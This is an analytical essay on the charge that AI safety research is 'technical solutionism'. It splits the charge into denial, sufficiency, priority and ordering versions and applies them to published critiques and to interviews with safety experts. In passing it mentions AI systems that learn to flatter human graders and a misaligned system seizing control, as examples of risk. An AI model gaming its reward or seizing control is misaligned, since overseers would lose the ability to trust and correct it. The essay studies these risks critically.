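# Strong and Weak Versions of the Technical Solutionism Charge Against AI Safety

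## What does the charge of technical solutionism say, in its strong and weak versions?

Technical solutionism is the habit of treating a problem with social or political causes as one that technology can solve, often without asking whether it should. Critics have long accused engineers of it, and some now accuse people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to reduce or prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The accusation varies in strength. One critic may mean that safety researchers see no politics in the danger at all, while another may mean that they see it but spend their budgets elsewhere. Either claim can be true while the other is false, because the first is about what researchers believe and the second is about how they spend money.

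### The field and its neighbours

Most of the argument is about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Developers cannot write those goals down in full, so they train a system on examples and rewards, and the reward only approximates what they want. A system that earns reward whenever a human grader likes its answer may learn to flatter graders. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as aligning a system with the rewards its designers intended rather than those they specified.

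AI governance covers the laws, norms, organisations and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Examples include treaties and laws that require developers to test a model before release. Part of the case for governance rests on structural risk, which is harm that arises from competition, incentives or many interacting actors, with no single faulty system or malicious user. Suppose two firms would each like to test a new model for six months, but both release after three because each fears the other will. Competition between the firms caused the early releases, so an engineer could not find the cause by inspecting either model.

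Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and calculation to work out how a person can do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do so, and the movement's donors fund a good deal of both technical safety research and governance research.

Critics often ask for a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as a single system. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes this approach as the study of how technology and society shape each other. A mobile phone, for example, cannot place a call without network operators, regulators and standards bodies, however well its engineers built it.

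A complaint about "AI safety" may be aimed at any of three groups, and it may fit one without fitting the other two. Company safety teams work on safety or alignment inside the firms that build the most advanced models. Independent theorists developed the theory of AI catastrophe outside those firms, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governance researchers here are only those policy researchers whose funding or career path came through effective altruism.

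Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three answers. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on biased algorithms or privacy counts as much as work on human extinction. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work counts to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would endorse the first definition if shown it, but speak and act according to one of the others. They prefer the first themselves, partly because a narrow definition can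 exclude useful experts when governments ask for advice.

How AI safety is defined can decide the solutionism charge before anyone looks at the evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the Engineering Conception excludes governance proposals, such as licensing AI models according to the computing power used to train them. On that definition, "AI safety ignores institutions" is close to true by stipulation, so it is not evidence about anyone's judgment. The Safety Conception includes licensing, audits and other governance work, which makes the claim much harder to defend. Yet even this definition leaves something out, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. A critic who complains that AI safety never addresses who has the right to decide may therefore have a point on any of the three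 definitions.

### From the technological fix to the solutionism trap

The idea is older than the term "technical solutionism". According to the historian Johnston (2018), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that solving a social problem requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, while solving a technological one takes far fewer decisions. For example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore asked how far technology could get around social problems without first removing their causes.

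His main examples were of that kind. The intrauterine device replaces a daily decision about birth control with a single one. Nuclear desalination would give California more water without asking Californians to use less. He thought the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than the religious leaders who urge people to love their neighbours.

Weinberg claimed less for technological fixes than his reputation suggests. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting them into effect takes social action. He conceded that "Technology will never replace social engineering", by which he meant the legal, moral and educational means of changing behaviour. He thought technology could give social engineers more options and more time. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) quotes his later recollection that he had meant inventions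 that could "help resolve" predominantly social problems.

Later summaries are harsher. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) present Weinberg as believing that technology can resolve social problems by turning them into engineering problems. They also count free air conditioning for Black households, as a remedy for riots, among his proposals, though his 1966 article mentions the idea only in a list of "really fanciful" fixes. Judging by that article, Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", did not deny the social side of any problem, so anyone who takes the term to imply a denial of politics is adding something the original did not contain.

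Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, shifted the complaint in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), part of which the magazine Policy Options reprinted. He took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning and called it "unabashedly pejorative". (The word itself goes back at least to the 1950s. Among the early uses that Sætra and Selinger collect, the closest to the modern one comes from a 1963 book on philanthropy and art museums, whose author, Daniel Fox, applied it to people who insist on technical solutions to conflicts over ideas, values and interests.)

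Morozov objected to how solutionists define problems, though he granted that their solutions might well work. For example, online courses in which students grade one another's essays may deliver facts well, but if education means training in how to think, their promoters have solved a different problem and claimed success. He also objected that a quick and cheap fix can drain political support from a slower and more demanding reform. Either complaint can be made without the other, and both apply to AI. A critic making the first would say that alignment researchers ask how to make a system follow its goals when they ought to ask why a handful of firms choose the goals. A critic making the second would say that technical progress gives legislators an excuse to do nothing.

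Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, brought the idea into machine learning. They criticised research on making algorithms fair and did not discuss AI safety. They described five traps for engineers who consider a technical system apart from its social context. The last is the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Engineers fall into it because they start with a model and then take in more and more of the social context around it. Every version of the problem they consider still includes the model, so they never ask whether to build one.

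The running example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A fairness researcher asks how to equalise the score's errors across racial groups. Selbst and colleagues would first ask whether a score is the right tool if the goal is to hold fewer people in jail before trial, since a court could instead presume release for anyone facing a non-violent charge. They argue that better modelling cannot help when people contest the meaning of fairness or keep changing it, because code fixes one meaning in place, or when the social system is too complex to model. They direct their criticism at the field's general method rather than at individual contributions, most of which they call "excellent on their own terms". They also accept that it is sometimes right to build the tool with care, as when a law requires it.

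Other authors have since defined the trap differently. Andrus and colleagues, who apply all five traps to AI safety and two neighbouring fields, describe it as the mistaken belief that technical solutions "alone" can solve complex social and political problems. Pi, in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, describes it as a tendency to default to technical solutions without examining the assumptions and power structures behind the problem. The term has therefore referred to an overlooked option, a false belief and a habit. These are different failings, because an engineer can fail to ask whether a system should be built without believing that building it will be enough.

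Sætra and Selinger try to distinguish techno-fixes from techno-solutionism. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change behaviour and leaves social norms as they are. Electric cars are one of their examples, so long as people keep driving as before. They define techno-solutionism as a more radical optimism about science and engineering that welcomes large changes in how people live, as in plans to manage the climate or to run a country's economy by computer. By these definitions, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb resembles a techno-fix, while the hope that an aligned superintelligence will end poverty and war is a clear example of techno-solutionism.

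Both definitions presuppose that the problem is social. A defender of alignment research can object that a model that ignores its instructions looks like an ordinary engineering failure, and that nobody calls brake design solutionism. The critic therefore needs the further premise that a large part of the danger from AI is social or political before the term can apply to alignment at all. Structural risk is the most direct argument for that premise. Whether alignment researchers accept the premise is an empirical question.

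### Four versions of the charge

The charge against AI safety combines at least four claims, and none of these works separates them. The names used below are for convenience.

| Version | The claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Alignment researchers deny that AI risk has social and political dimensions. | Statements by them, in print or in surveys, that the danger is purely technical | The same people discussing races, incentives or abuse of power as sources of danger |
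| Sufficiency | They admit those dimensions but believe that solving alignment is enough for a safe outcome. | Plans or forecasts in which nothing else has to go right after alignment | Statements that aligned systems could still bring disaster, for instance through a war or a coup |
| Priority | They put too much money, talent and attention into technical work compared with other means. | Figures on spending and staff, with an argument that the next dollar would do more elsewhere | Evidence that the next dollar does most in technical work |
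| Ordering | They treat institutions as downstream, as something that technical success will settle or that can wait until after it. | Advice to put off rules until technical results arrive | Support for binding rules now, whatever the state of the science |

The strong version of the charge is that researchers deny the non-technical side of AI safety. A technical paper's failure to mention that side is poor evidence of denial, because such papers leave out most things. A few sincere statements are enough to refute the charge against a named person, but refuting it for a group takes something like a survey. A critic can reply that such statements are lip service and that conduct shows what people really think. That may be so, but a critic who cites how researchers spend their time is usually now arguing for the priority charge.

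Sufficiency is harder to pin down, because people seldom write "if we solve alignment, all will be well", and because the claim depends on what "solve" means. If a solved system does whatever its operator intends, alignment is not enough, because the operator may intend a coup. If a solved system acts for the good of everyone, alignment is sufficient nearly by definition, but somebody still has to settle the political question of what counts as good. Two people can therefore disagree about sufficiency because they mean different things by "alignment".

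The priority charge needs a benchmark. To show that nine tenths of a budget is too much to spend on technical work, critics have to estimate what the money would have achieved elsewhere, which is far harder than measuring the share itself.

Ordering combines two ideas that are sometimes held separately. The first is that technical success will lead to good institutions, and the second is that building institutions can wait. A mild form of the second is common sense, since a law that requires a safety test is of little use before a test exists. To support the charge, the critic has to show that useful rules were available earlier and that delaying them did harm.

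### How the versions bear on each other

Denying that the danger has a political part leads naturally to the belief that alignment is enough. The belief doesn't strictly follow, because a denier could hold that other technical problems, such as protecting a model from thieves, remain after alignment. Someone can also believe alignment is enough without denying the political part. They might describe the rivalry between firms and states in detail and still expect aligned AI to resolve it, by giving better advice or by making everyone rich enough to stop fighting.

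Priority and ordering are independent. A funder may insist that governments act this year but give nearly all its money to laboratories. A research director who divides a budget sensibly between the two kinds of work may still tell legislators to wait.

The priority charge also depends on the sufficiency view being false. If alignment were enough, and achievable, heavy spending on it might be justified. A critic who says too much is spent on alignment therefore has to argue against the sufficiency view at some point, and cannot just cite it as another symptom of solutionism.

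Refuting denial does not refute the two weak versions, priority and ordering. If anything, it leaves the researcher slightly more open to them, because someone who knows about the politics and funds only technical work cannot plead ignorance. Proving a weak version does not establish denial either. A person may do only technical work because they trained in mathematics, because it is their job, or because they think others are better placed to do the rest. Critics tend to overlook these explanations and infer denial, which is an easy mistake because a person who denied the politics would also do only technical work.

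That last possibility is a case of bracketing, which means setting a question aside in a piece of work while accepting that it exists and that the answer matters, rather than denying that there is anything to ask. Sætra and Selinger compare a techno-fix to a plaster on a bleeding child. Someone who treats the symptom may still know and care about the cause. A fair test is whether the researcher, when asked, can say what the bracketed question is and how a bad answer to it would spoil the work.

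Bracketing politics answers the denial charge, but not every charge. Sætra and Selinger retell a favourite example of Howard Scott, who led the Technocracy movement before Weinberg's time. Passengers used to hurt themselves jumping on and off open streetcars, and closed streetcars stopped this after bans and fines had failed. The example is convincing until someone asks why engineers had built open streetcars in the first place. The solutionism trap described by Selbst and colleagues is similar, in that engineers set a question aside at the start and never return to it. A field that sets politics aside every year, and assigns nobody to work on it, is not guilty of denial but may still deserve the priority charge or the ordering charge.

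Each version also describes what people believe or do and judges it to be a mistake. Morozov made that judgment part of the word's meaning, so calling someone a solutionist is already a criticism. Sætra and Selinger removed it, arguing that anyone who denounces a technological remedy should give reasons beyond the label. The distinction matters because a defender can accept the description and dispute the judgment, as Weinberg did. He agreed that the great federal laboratories were built for technology and not for social questions, but concluded that the government should use them on social problems anyway because they were what it had. An alignment researcher can likewise admit that most of the money goes to technical work and argue that this is how it should be spent.

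### Four invented researchers

Ruth studies the inner workings of neural networks. She thinks AI is dangerous because firms are racing each other and regulators are weak. She also expects that a truly aligned system, once built, will advise governments so well that the races end. Since she doubts that anyone will build it in time, she gives half her budget to policy work and campaigns for testing laws now. If her expectation is wrong, the sufficiency version of the charge applies to her, but no other version does. Her policy work doesn't change this, because she can believe that alignment would be enough while doubting that it will arrive in time.

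Suppose Oskar runs a grant fund and says in every talk that alignment will not be enough and that governments should act this year. Nineteen of his twenty grants go to technical projects because he can judge machine-learning proposals but not political ones. If a careful review finds that several policy proposals he turned down would have reduced the danger more than the technical ones he funded, then only the priority version of the charge applies to him.

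Ingrid heads an institute that splits its money evenly between technical and policy research, and nobody objects to the split. She doesn't think alignment is enough, but she thinks no one can write a sensible rule until scientists know what an aligned system looks like. So her policy staff study the history of aviation law, and she tells legislators to wait. The ordering version of the charge is true of her, because a duty to report serious accidents would not require that knowledge, and accidents go unreported while the legislators wait.

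Paul writes papers about reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training. None of the papers discusses politics. In conversation, he says that a race between firms could make his work useless and that he would vote for licensing now. He works on reward models because he trained as a statistician. Paul brackets political questions, meaning that he leaves them out of his papers without denying that they matter, so no version of the charge applies to him.

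None of the four is a denier, because denial is hard to find on its own. Someone who thinks the danger is not political will usually devote no resources to politics either, so the priority charge will seem to apply to them too.

Suppose a critic writes that Oskar's fund "denies that AI is political". When someone asks for evidence, she points to the nineteen grants. Together with the review, the grants make a fair case for the priority charge, but they don't show that the fund denies AI is political. Once the challenge has passed, she goes back to writing about denial. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey, after the castle whose owner lives in the comfortable courtyard and retreats to the tower only under attack.

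Oskar's defender makes the opposite mistake. He plays recordings of talks in which Oskar speaks at length about races and regulators, and declares that the criticism has collapsed. The recordings refute only one sentence of it. The rejected policy proposals are still in the drawer, and nobody has discussed whether they were better than the ones that won. The defender might also cite Ruth, who describes the politics of AI more vividly than anyone. That would refute the denial charge, but the discussion would never reach her own mistake, if she is making one.

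A critic who counts Paul's papers and finds no politics in them has shown nothing about what Paul believes. But suppose the field employs a thousand researchers like Paul and ten people who know how a parliament works. Even if all of the researchers can honestly give Paul's answer, the field may still put too much of its talent into technical work. The priority charge would then apply to whoever decides how many such researchers to hire.

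## What have the critics written, and about whom?

The critic who cited Oskar's nineteen grants is invented, and published critics have mostly been more careful. Nearly all the best-known critical texts make a weaker claim than denial. They often leave unclear who should answer the charge, which might be a government, a company or the users of a web forum.

### Critics of government plans in 2023

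Three of these texts appeared in 2023, while the British government was preparing the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that deal with harm from existing products. Britain had also just put £100 million into a "Foundation Model Taskforce". Lazar and Nelson called "the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety" inadequate and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.

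Lazar and Nelson objected to the research priorities that companies and governments were then setting, so theirs is the priority charge. They could call that agenda inadequate without claiming that anyone thought it adequate. Lazar's later remarks are consistent with this. That November he helped run a workshop that, according to Stanford HAI (2024), brought safety researchers into conversation with people who study fairness and accountability in AI. According to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he thought the best hope lay in combining "deep technical work" with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. He did not ask anyone to stop doing technical work. In their abstract, he and Nelson do not attribute the prevailing agenda to anyone in particular.

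Aaron Snoswell, an Australian AI researcher, put the charge more strongly in a 2023 article for The Conversation. He wrote that "many in Silicon Valley" see safety in terms of alignment and so miss present harms such as bias and exploited labour. He considered goals like preventing human extinction too narrow, because a superintelligent AI could meet them and still do immense harm. He also objected that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, when that should be decided through public debate and democratic institutions. He concluded that "the impacts of technology on society can't be addressed using technology alone."

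In that sentence, Snoswell at least implies that somebody thinks technology alone will be enough, which is the sufficiency charge. His main example is OpenAI's "superalignment" plan to build a roughly human-level AI and have it help with the research needed to align a superintelligent one. Snoswell pointed out that OpenAI would have to align the helper first, and he thought the plan postponed the question of whose values to use. Both objections are reasonable. But a research plan covers what one team intends to do, and a team could pursue this one while believing that nothing will go well without legislation. Snoswell himself allowed that alignment research might be useful.

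*A shrinking path to safety*, an Edinburgh Futures Institute essay about a hiring drive, has the harshest wording. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, wrote it in response to the first progress report of the same British taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce's staff announced that they were hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed" and asked for more experts to join. Vallor and Luger replied with cases from other fields. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women went on to die in car crashes at much higher rates than men. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, routinely missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. In each case the engineers had left out people whom a colleague from another discipline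 might have thought of.

Vallor and Luger warned the British government against "treating safety as a purely technical problem to be cleverly solved". Taken literally, that describes denial. But they were writing about a recruitment plan and named no alignment researcher, and the plan is weak evidence of denial even by the government. A ministry that lacks machine-learning staff may advertise for them without holding any view about what safety consists of. By Vallor and Luger's own account, the taskforce's advisory board also drew on national security, a field outside computer science. The plan gives better grounds for their other question, whether investing in technical expertise "alone" leads to safety, which belongs with the sufficiency charge. They also overstate their own case once, when they call safety a human and social concern and "not a technical one", since their next sentence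 gives technical work a share of the task.

### A community and its four sites

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is more useful for identifying whom the critics write about. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. It studies AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed explained the project's origin in the podcast episode *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to causes close to effective altruism. Ahmed had known the AI safety crowd as a close-knit group on the edge of academic events, and she wanted to see how the money would change it. She found that some computer science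 professors took grants that released them from teaching, without looking into the ideological project behind the money.

Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites of the community's life, which the abstract at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists:

- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers find the community and choose jobs
- AI forecasting, in which people put dates and probabilities on future developments
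- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on a question the sponsor has chosen

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct, describes the study as an ethnography, the close observation of a group's customs. The findings it picks out include close-knit networks, shared jargon, and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It also mentions the risk of monoculture, in which everyone in a field comes to think alike.

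This method is good at showing what a community rewards. If the prizes go to work on the insides of neural networks, career advisers recommend that work, and the forum's most admired posts are about it, the community's effort will be narrow whatever its members privately think, and an observer can establish that without interviewing anyone. Ahmed and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes their statement that the community's research and policy proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". This is the priority charge, with the added complaint that the community ignores work from outside its own disciplines.

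It is harder to learn what members believe from the same four sites. A prize shows what its sponsor will pay for, forums over-represent people who like to post, and research papers may leave politics out, as Paul's do. Finding out what most members think would take a survey. The choice of sites also matters, since a study of the policy institutes where some members work would presumably have found more politics.

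Some of the critics' remarks count against denial. The sentence about convergence refers to "policy proposals", so the community was making some. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Jenna Burrell, complained to Hendrix that nonprofits tied to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously to what we should do now) spend $10 million a year on Congressional fellowships. He worried that the money crowds out other ways of thinking, and he may be right. But people who saw no politics in AI would have little reason to fund fellows in Congress.

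Other writers who cite the study mostly keep its claim at the same strength. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes the study to describe a culture "focused primarily on the technical problem of aligning AI", which is still a claim about emphasis because of the word "primarily".

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the same journal, make a different accusation. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they criticise. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly anything a human can, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also say that the people pursuing AGI centralise power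 and harm marginalised groups while using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

None of the four versions of the solutionism charge fits Gebru and Torres's criticism. They accuse a movement of having bad politics, and a critic can't easily accuse the same people of failing to notice politics. Torres told Hendrix that the field of AI safety came directly out of that movement, as did DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If so, the field's origins still don't show what someone who joined an alignment team last year thinks about regulators.

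Their remedy is also more technical than one might expect. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols. In the same podcast, Burrell likened this to a return to traditional engineering. She gave the example of a system that only diagnoses a disease, which its makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling.

### Dobbe and the International AI Safety Report

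*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticizes a single document, the International AI Safety Report, so readers can check the charge against it. In January 2025, 96 experts published the report, a survey of nearly 300 pages on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, replied within about a week. He writes from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in software-based systems and counts management, law and human error among their causes. He relies mostly on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers.

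Dobbe starts from the claim that safety is a property of a whole system, including the model, the people operating it, their instructions and the organisation around them, whereas reliability can be a property of a single component. According to Leveson, engineers keep confusing the two, and Dobbe thinks the experts did so again when they measured progress in safety by how dependably a model avoids unsafe behaviour. He points out that malicious users can reliably marginalise a group of people with accurate facial recognition. He adds that aviation can safely use weather models that are sometimes wrong, because real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes.

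The weather example is stronger than the facial recognition one. If an airline cut that pilot training, flying would become more dangerous, but a test of the model would not detect the change because the model's error rate would stay the same. The experts define safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, expressly including being "used for nefarious purposes", so an accurate facial recognition system that helps to persecute a minority is already unsafe by their definition. Dobbe partly concedes this when he says the wording leaves an opening for a broader view.

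By Dobbe's own account, the Safety Report does not deny that AI risk is social. It includes a category of systemic risks, among them labour market disruption, market concentration, environmental damage and a global divide in AI research. It also discusses competitive pressure that leads firms to neglect risk management, which is structural risk as the term is used here, and the gap between what companies and governments know about the companies' systems. Its section on reducing risk begins by recommending system safety approaches. Dobbe makes the priority charge, but about space in the report rather than funding. He objects that the executive summary omits the system safety recommendation and that the section deals mainly with technical methods. He writes that the sociotechnical understanding is "partly acknowledged" but "otherwise ignored in its core focus and framing".

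A defender could say that the experts set institutions aside in order to survey technical methods, as a review of brake design might leave out speed limits. Dobbe's best reply is the glossary's definition of a "system" as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. A reader looking for ways to make such a system safer will think of better filters and is less likely to think of staff training, work protocols or a ban. This resembles the solutionism trap and is better evidence than a page count, though it shows only how the document frames the problem, not what the 96 experts believe.

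Dobbe also worries about the framing's influence on the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Union was then drafting. The code's working groups dealt with technical and non-technical measures separately, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, was also a chair of the group on technical risk mitigation. Dobbe thinks this division neglects the interaction between people and software, where many accidents begin. European officials did include non-technical measures in the drafting, so here too his objection is to how the two kinds of measures are combined and how much weight each gets.

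Dobbe ends by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can judge a model safe without knowing the setting, and a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. This conclusion goes further than his argument supports, since the makers of a general-purpose model could still claim safety for one use at a time. Dobbe seems to allow for this when he advises people in safety-critical work to prefer simpler systems they can analyse.

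His verdict is on the 2025 edition and shouldn't be assumed to apply to the 2026 edition. A comparison should focus on the points he relied on, above all whether the definition of a system now includes its users and whether the summary now includes institutional measures alongside technical ones. A longer list of social risks wouldn't answer his criticism, because he granted that the 2025 list was broad.

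### "AI safety as a field"

Yulu Pi's commentary on solutionism, a 2025 preprint on Qeios, has the broadest target. Pi writes that "AI safety as a field must remain vigilant against the solutionism trap", which is more a warning than a finding, and describes three symptoms. Researchers treat AGI as inevitable, so they ask how to make it safe before anyone has asked whether to build it. Pi's counterexamples are nuclear weapons and human embryo research, where societies limited the research itself. Researchers also neglect the power of the companies and donors who fund their work. Finally, they leave governance to closed meetings of experts, such as the British summit, whereas the organisers of the 2025 summit in France gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens.

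Only the complaint about inevitability is clearly about solutionism. The others concern conflicts of interest and closed doors, and a field that worked only on law could have both problems. Pi's main example is even evidence against the denial charge. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, helped to draft a California bill on advanced AI models while he was running a company that evaluates such models. Pi presents this as a conflict of interest, and it may well have been one, but it also shows a technical researcher trying to get a law passed. Pi mostly complains of neglect, so the commentary fits the priority charge best, though it criticises researchers, evaluation organisations, companies and summit hosts alike.

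Micha Elsner, of Ohio State University, reviewed the commentary for Qeios and identified a problem with its target. Elsner (2025) wondered whether the research Pi calls for already exists outside "AI safety", because many prominent critics of these systems avoid the term "AI" altogether. There may be too little critical research, or there may be plenty that a disciplinary boundary separates from safety research, or decision-makers may read only one of the two literatures. These problems need different remedies, since new grants would help with a shortage but wouldn't change what decision-makers read. Elsner also summarised Pi as describing a search for technical solutions "that ignores the larger social perspective". "Ignores" is a little stronger than most of what Pi wrote, and small changes like this can move the charge towards denial.

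In a 2026 paper, Smart and colleagues, including Ahmed, tried to measure the problem. They started from four influential papers on training AI systems. Most of these were about learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cite these four, ranked them by number of citations, and kept 94 that treat human values as a central concern. They then read each one to see, among other questions, whether it defines "value" and whether it takes values to be measurable. Most of the papers don't define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues call value alignment "predominantly a technical field even though its underlying premise is sociotechnical".

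Smart and colleagues grew their sample from four papers on training methods, so it leans technical, and the study can't show how much of AI safety as a whole looks like this. The result is still fairly damning for the literature it covers, because they had already excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. It supports the priority charge, or more exactly a charge that researchers don't ask a necessary question.

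The sufficiency charge has much less support in the same paper. Smart and colleagues attribute to alignment researchers the belief that aligning AI systems can avert catastrophes in which misaligned systems escape human control. That belief is nearly true by definition, and it is much weaker than the belief that alignment is enough. They go further in saying that "many of these same people" think aligned AI could bring about a utopia without work, but they cite nobody for this. They also cite Gebru and Torres for the claim that alignment's "technical focus" helps developers evade accountability. In the abstract of that paper, Gebru and Torres attribute the evasion to the language of safety, not to a technical focus.

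Insiders have made similar complaints. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) told fellow AI researchers that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of corporate ethics and geopolitics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025) proposes extending safety work in the direction Lazar and Nelson wanted. Its co-authors include Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for technical alignment research.

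### Denial as a stereotype

One essay does describe denial explicitly, but as a caricature. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) updates a 2023 piece by Bristow and Thorburn about the quarrel between "Ethics" and "Alignment", their names for the two supposed camps. According to the stereotype, Alignment "regards the problems as technical in nature", while Ethics regards them as social. The authors say they don't endorse these descriptions, and they advise readers who are short of time to skip to the debunking.

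The caricature isn't consistent. In the same list, Alignment holds that geopolitics, economics and game theory partly determine the future and that individuals can't control them. Someone who believes this has noticed the politics but lost hope of changing it, which might also be a reason to stick to technical work.

Bristow and colleagues find that, in their actual positions, both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability and support many of the same policy proposals. But they also list real differences, including that Alignment's work aims at "technical solutions to abstractly formulated theoretical problems" instead of existing social realities. So they drop the claim about what alignment researchers believe and keep the one about what those researchers work on. They base this on each side's publications, not a survey, and publications alone can't support a much stronger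 conclusion.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Version | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lazar and Nelson | Priority | A "prevailing technical agenda", attributed to nobody in particular |
| Snoswell | Sufficiency, by implication | "Many in Silicon Valley", with OpenAI's superalignment plan as the example |
| Vallor and Luger | Sufficiency, in words close to denial | The British government's taskforce and summit |
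| Ahmed and colleagues | Priority | A community identified through four kinds of activity |
| Gebru and Torres | None of the four | The movement to build AGI |
| Dobbe | Priority | The 2025 International AI Safety Report, and a "dominant AI safety discourse" |
| Pi | Priority | "AI safety as a field", along with evaluators, companies and summits |
| Smart and colleagues | Priority, with sufficiency in passing | 94 alignment papers, and unnamed safety researchers |
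| Critch | Sufficiency | Researchers who hope technical work will help however others use it |

None of the nine texts says outright that alignment researchers deny the social and political side of AI risk. Eight make a weaker charge, which is mainly the priority charge in five and the sufficiency charge in three. None of the nine makes the ordering charge its main point. The classification takes some judgment, and a stricter reader might move Vallor and Luger into the denial row, but their target would still be a government, not alignment researchers.

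Four of the nine (Lazar and Nelson, Snoswell, Pi, and Critch) leave their target largely undefined. Dobbe examines a specific body of writing and then extends the criticism to a less clearly defined group, as do Smart and colleagues. Only the other three identify their targets fairly precisely, and one of them isn't making a solutionism charge.

No text tests the charge separately against company safety teams, independent theorists and governance researchers. Ahmed and colleagues come nearest to covering all three, but they treat people in industry, academia and policy organisations as one community. Their finding could be right about that community's output as a whole but wrong about the output of the safety teams, the theorists or the governance researchers.

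## Do alignment researchers deny that AI risk is social and political?

Few alignment researchers deny on the record that AI risk is social and political, and many say unprompted that it is. The sufficiency charge is harder to settle because nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of them about it. The evidence consists of one set of interviews, a few surveys on related questions, some workshops and research agendas, and an argument in a comment thread where each side relied on its own impression of the field.

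### What researchers say when someone asks

The interviews come closest to addressing the right question. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published, an interviewer spoke to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts all got roughly the same questions but could answer at length and change the subject. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of humanity's long-term prospects, and to say what the community had done to prevent it.

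Someone who thought alignment was the whole problem would presumably say that the community had solved alignment, and stop there. The interviewees stressed a wider range of things:

| What prevented the catastrophe | Interviewees who stressed it |
| --- | --- |
| Technical solutions | 8 |
| Regulation | 7 |
| A safety mindset among AI developers | 6 |
| Better understanding of the problem | 4 |
| Slower AI development | 3 |

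The numbers add up to more than 17, so some people gave more than one answer. Two others said they were not enthusiastic about regulation. The technical and political answers also overlap more than the table shows. Five of the eight who stressed technical solutions meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models, and the most common regulatory proposal was a law requiring such tests before release.

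The interviewer also asked how a catastrophe might happen. Seven people accepted some version of the standard story, in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two rejected it. Some described structural risks instead. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield imagined AI systems spreading through banking and law without learning to follow social rules, until people lose trust in those institutions and abandon them, as depositors do in a bank run. David Krueger said the "fundamental underlying issue" was how bad humanity is at global coordination.

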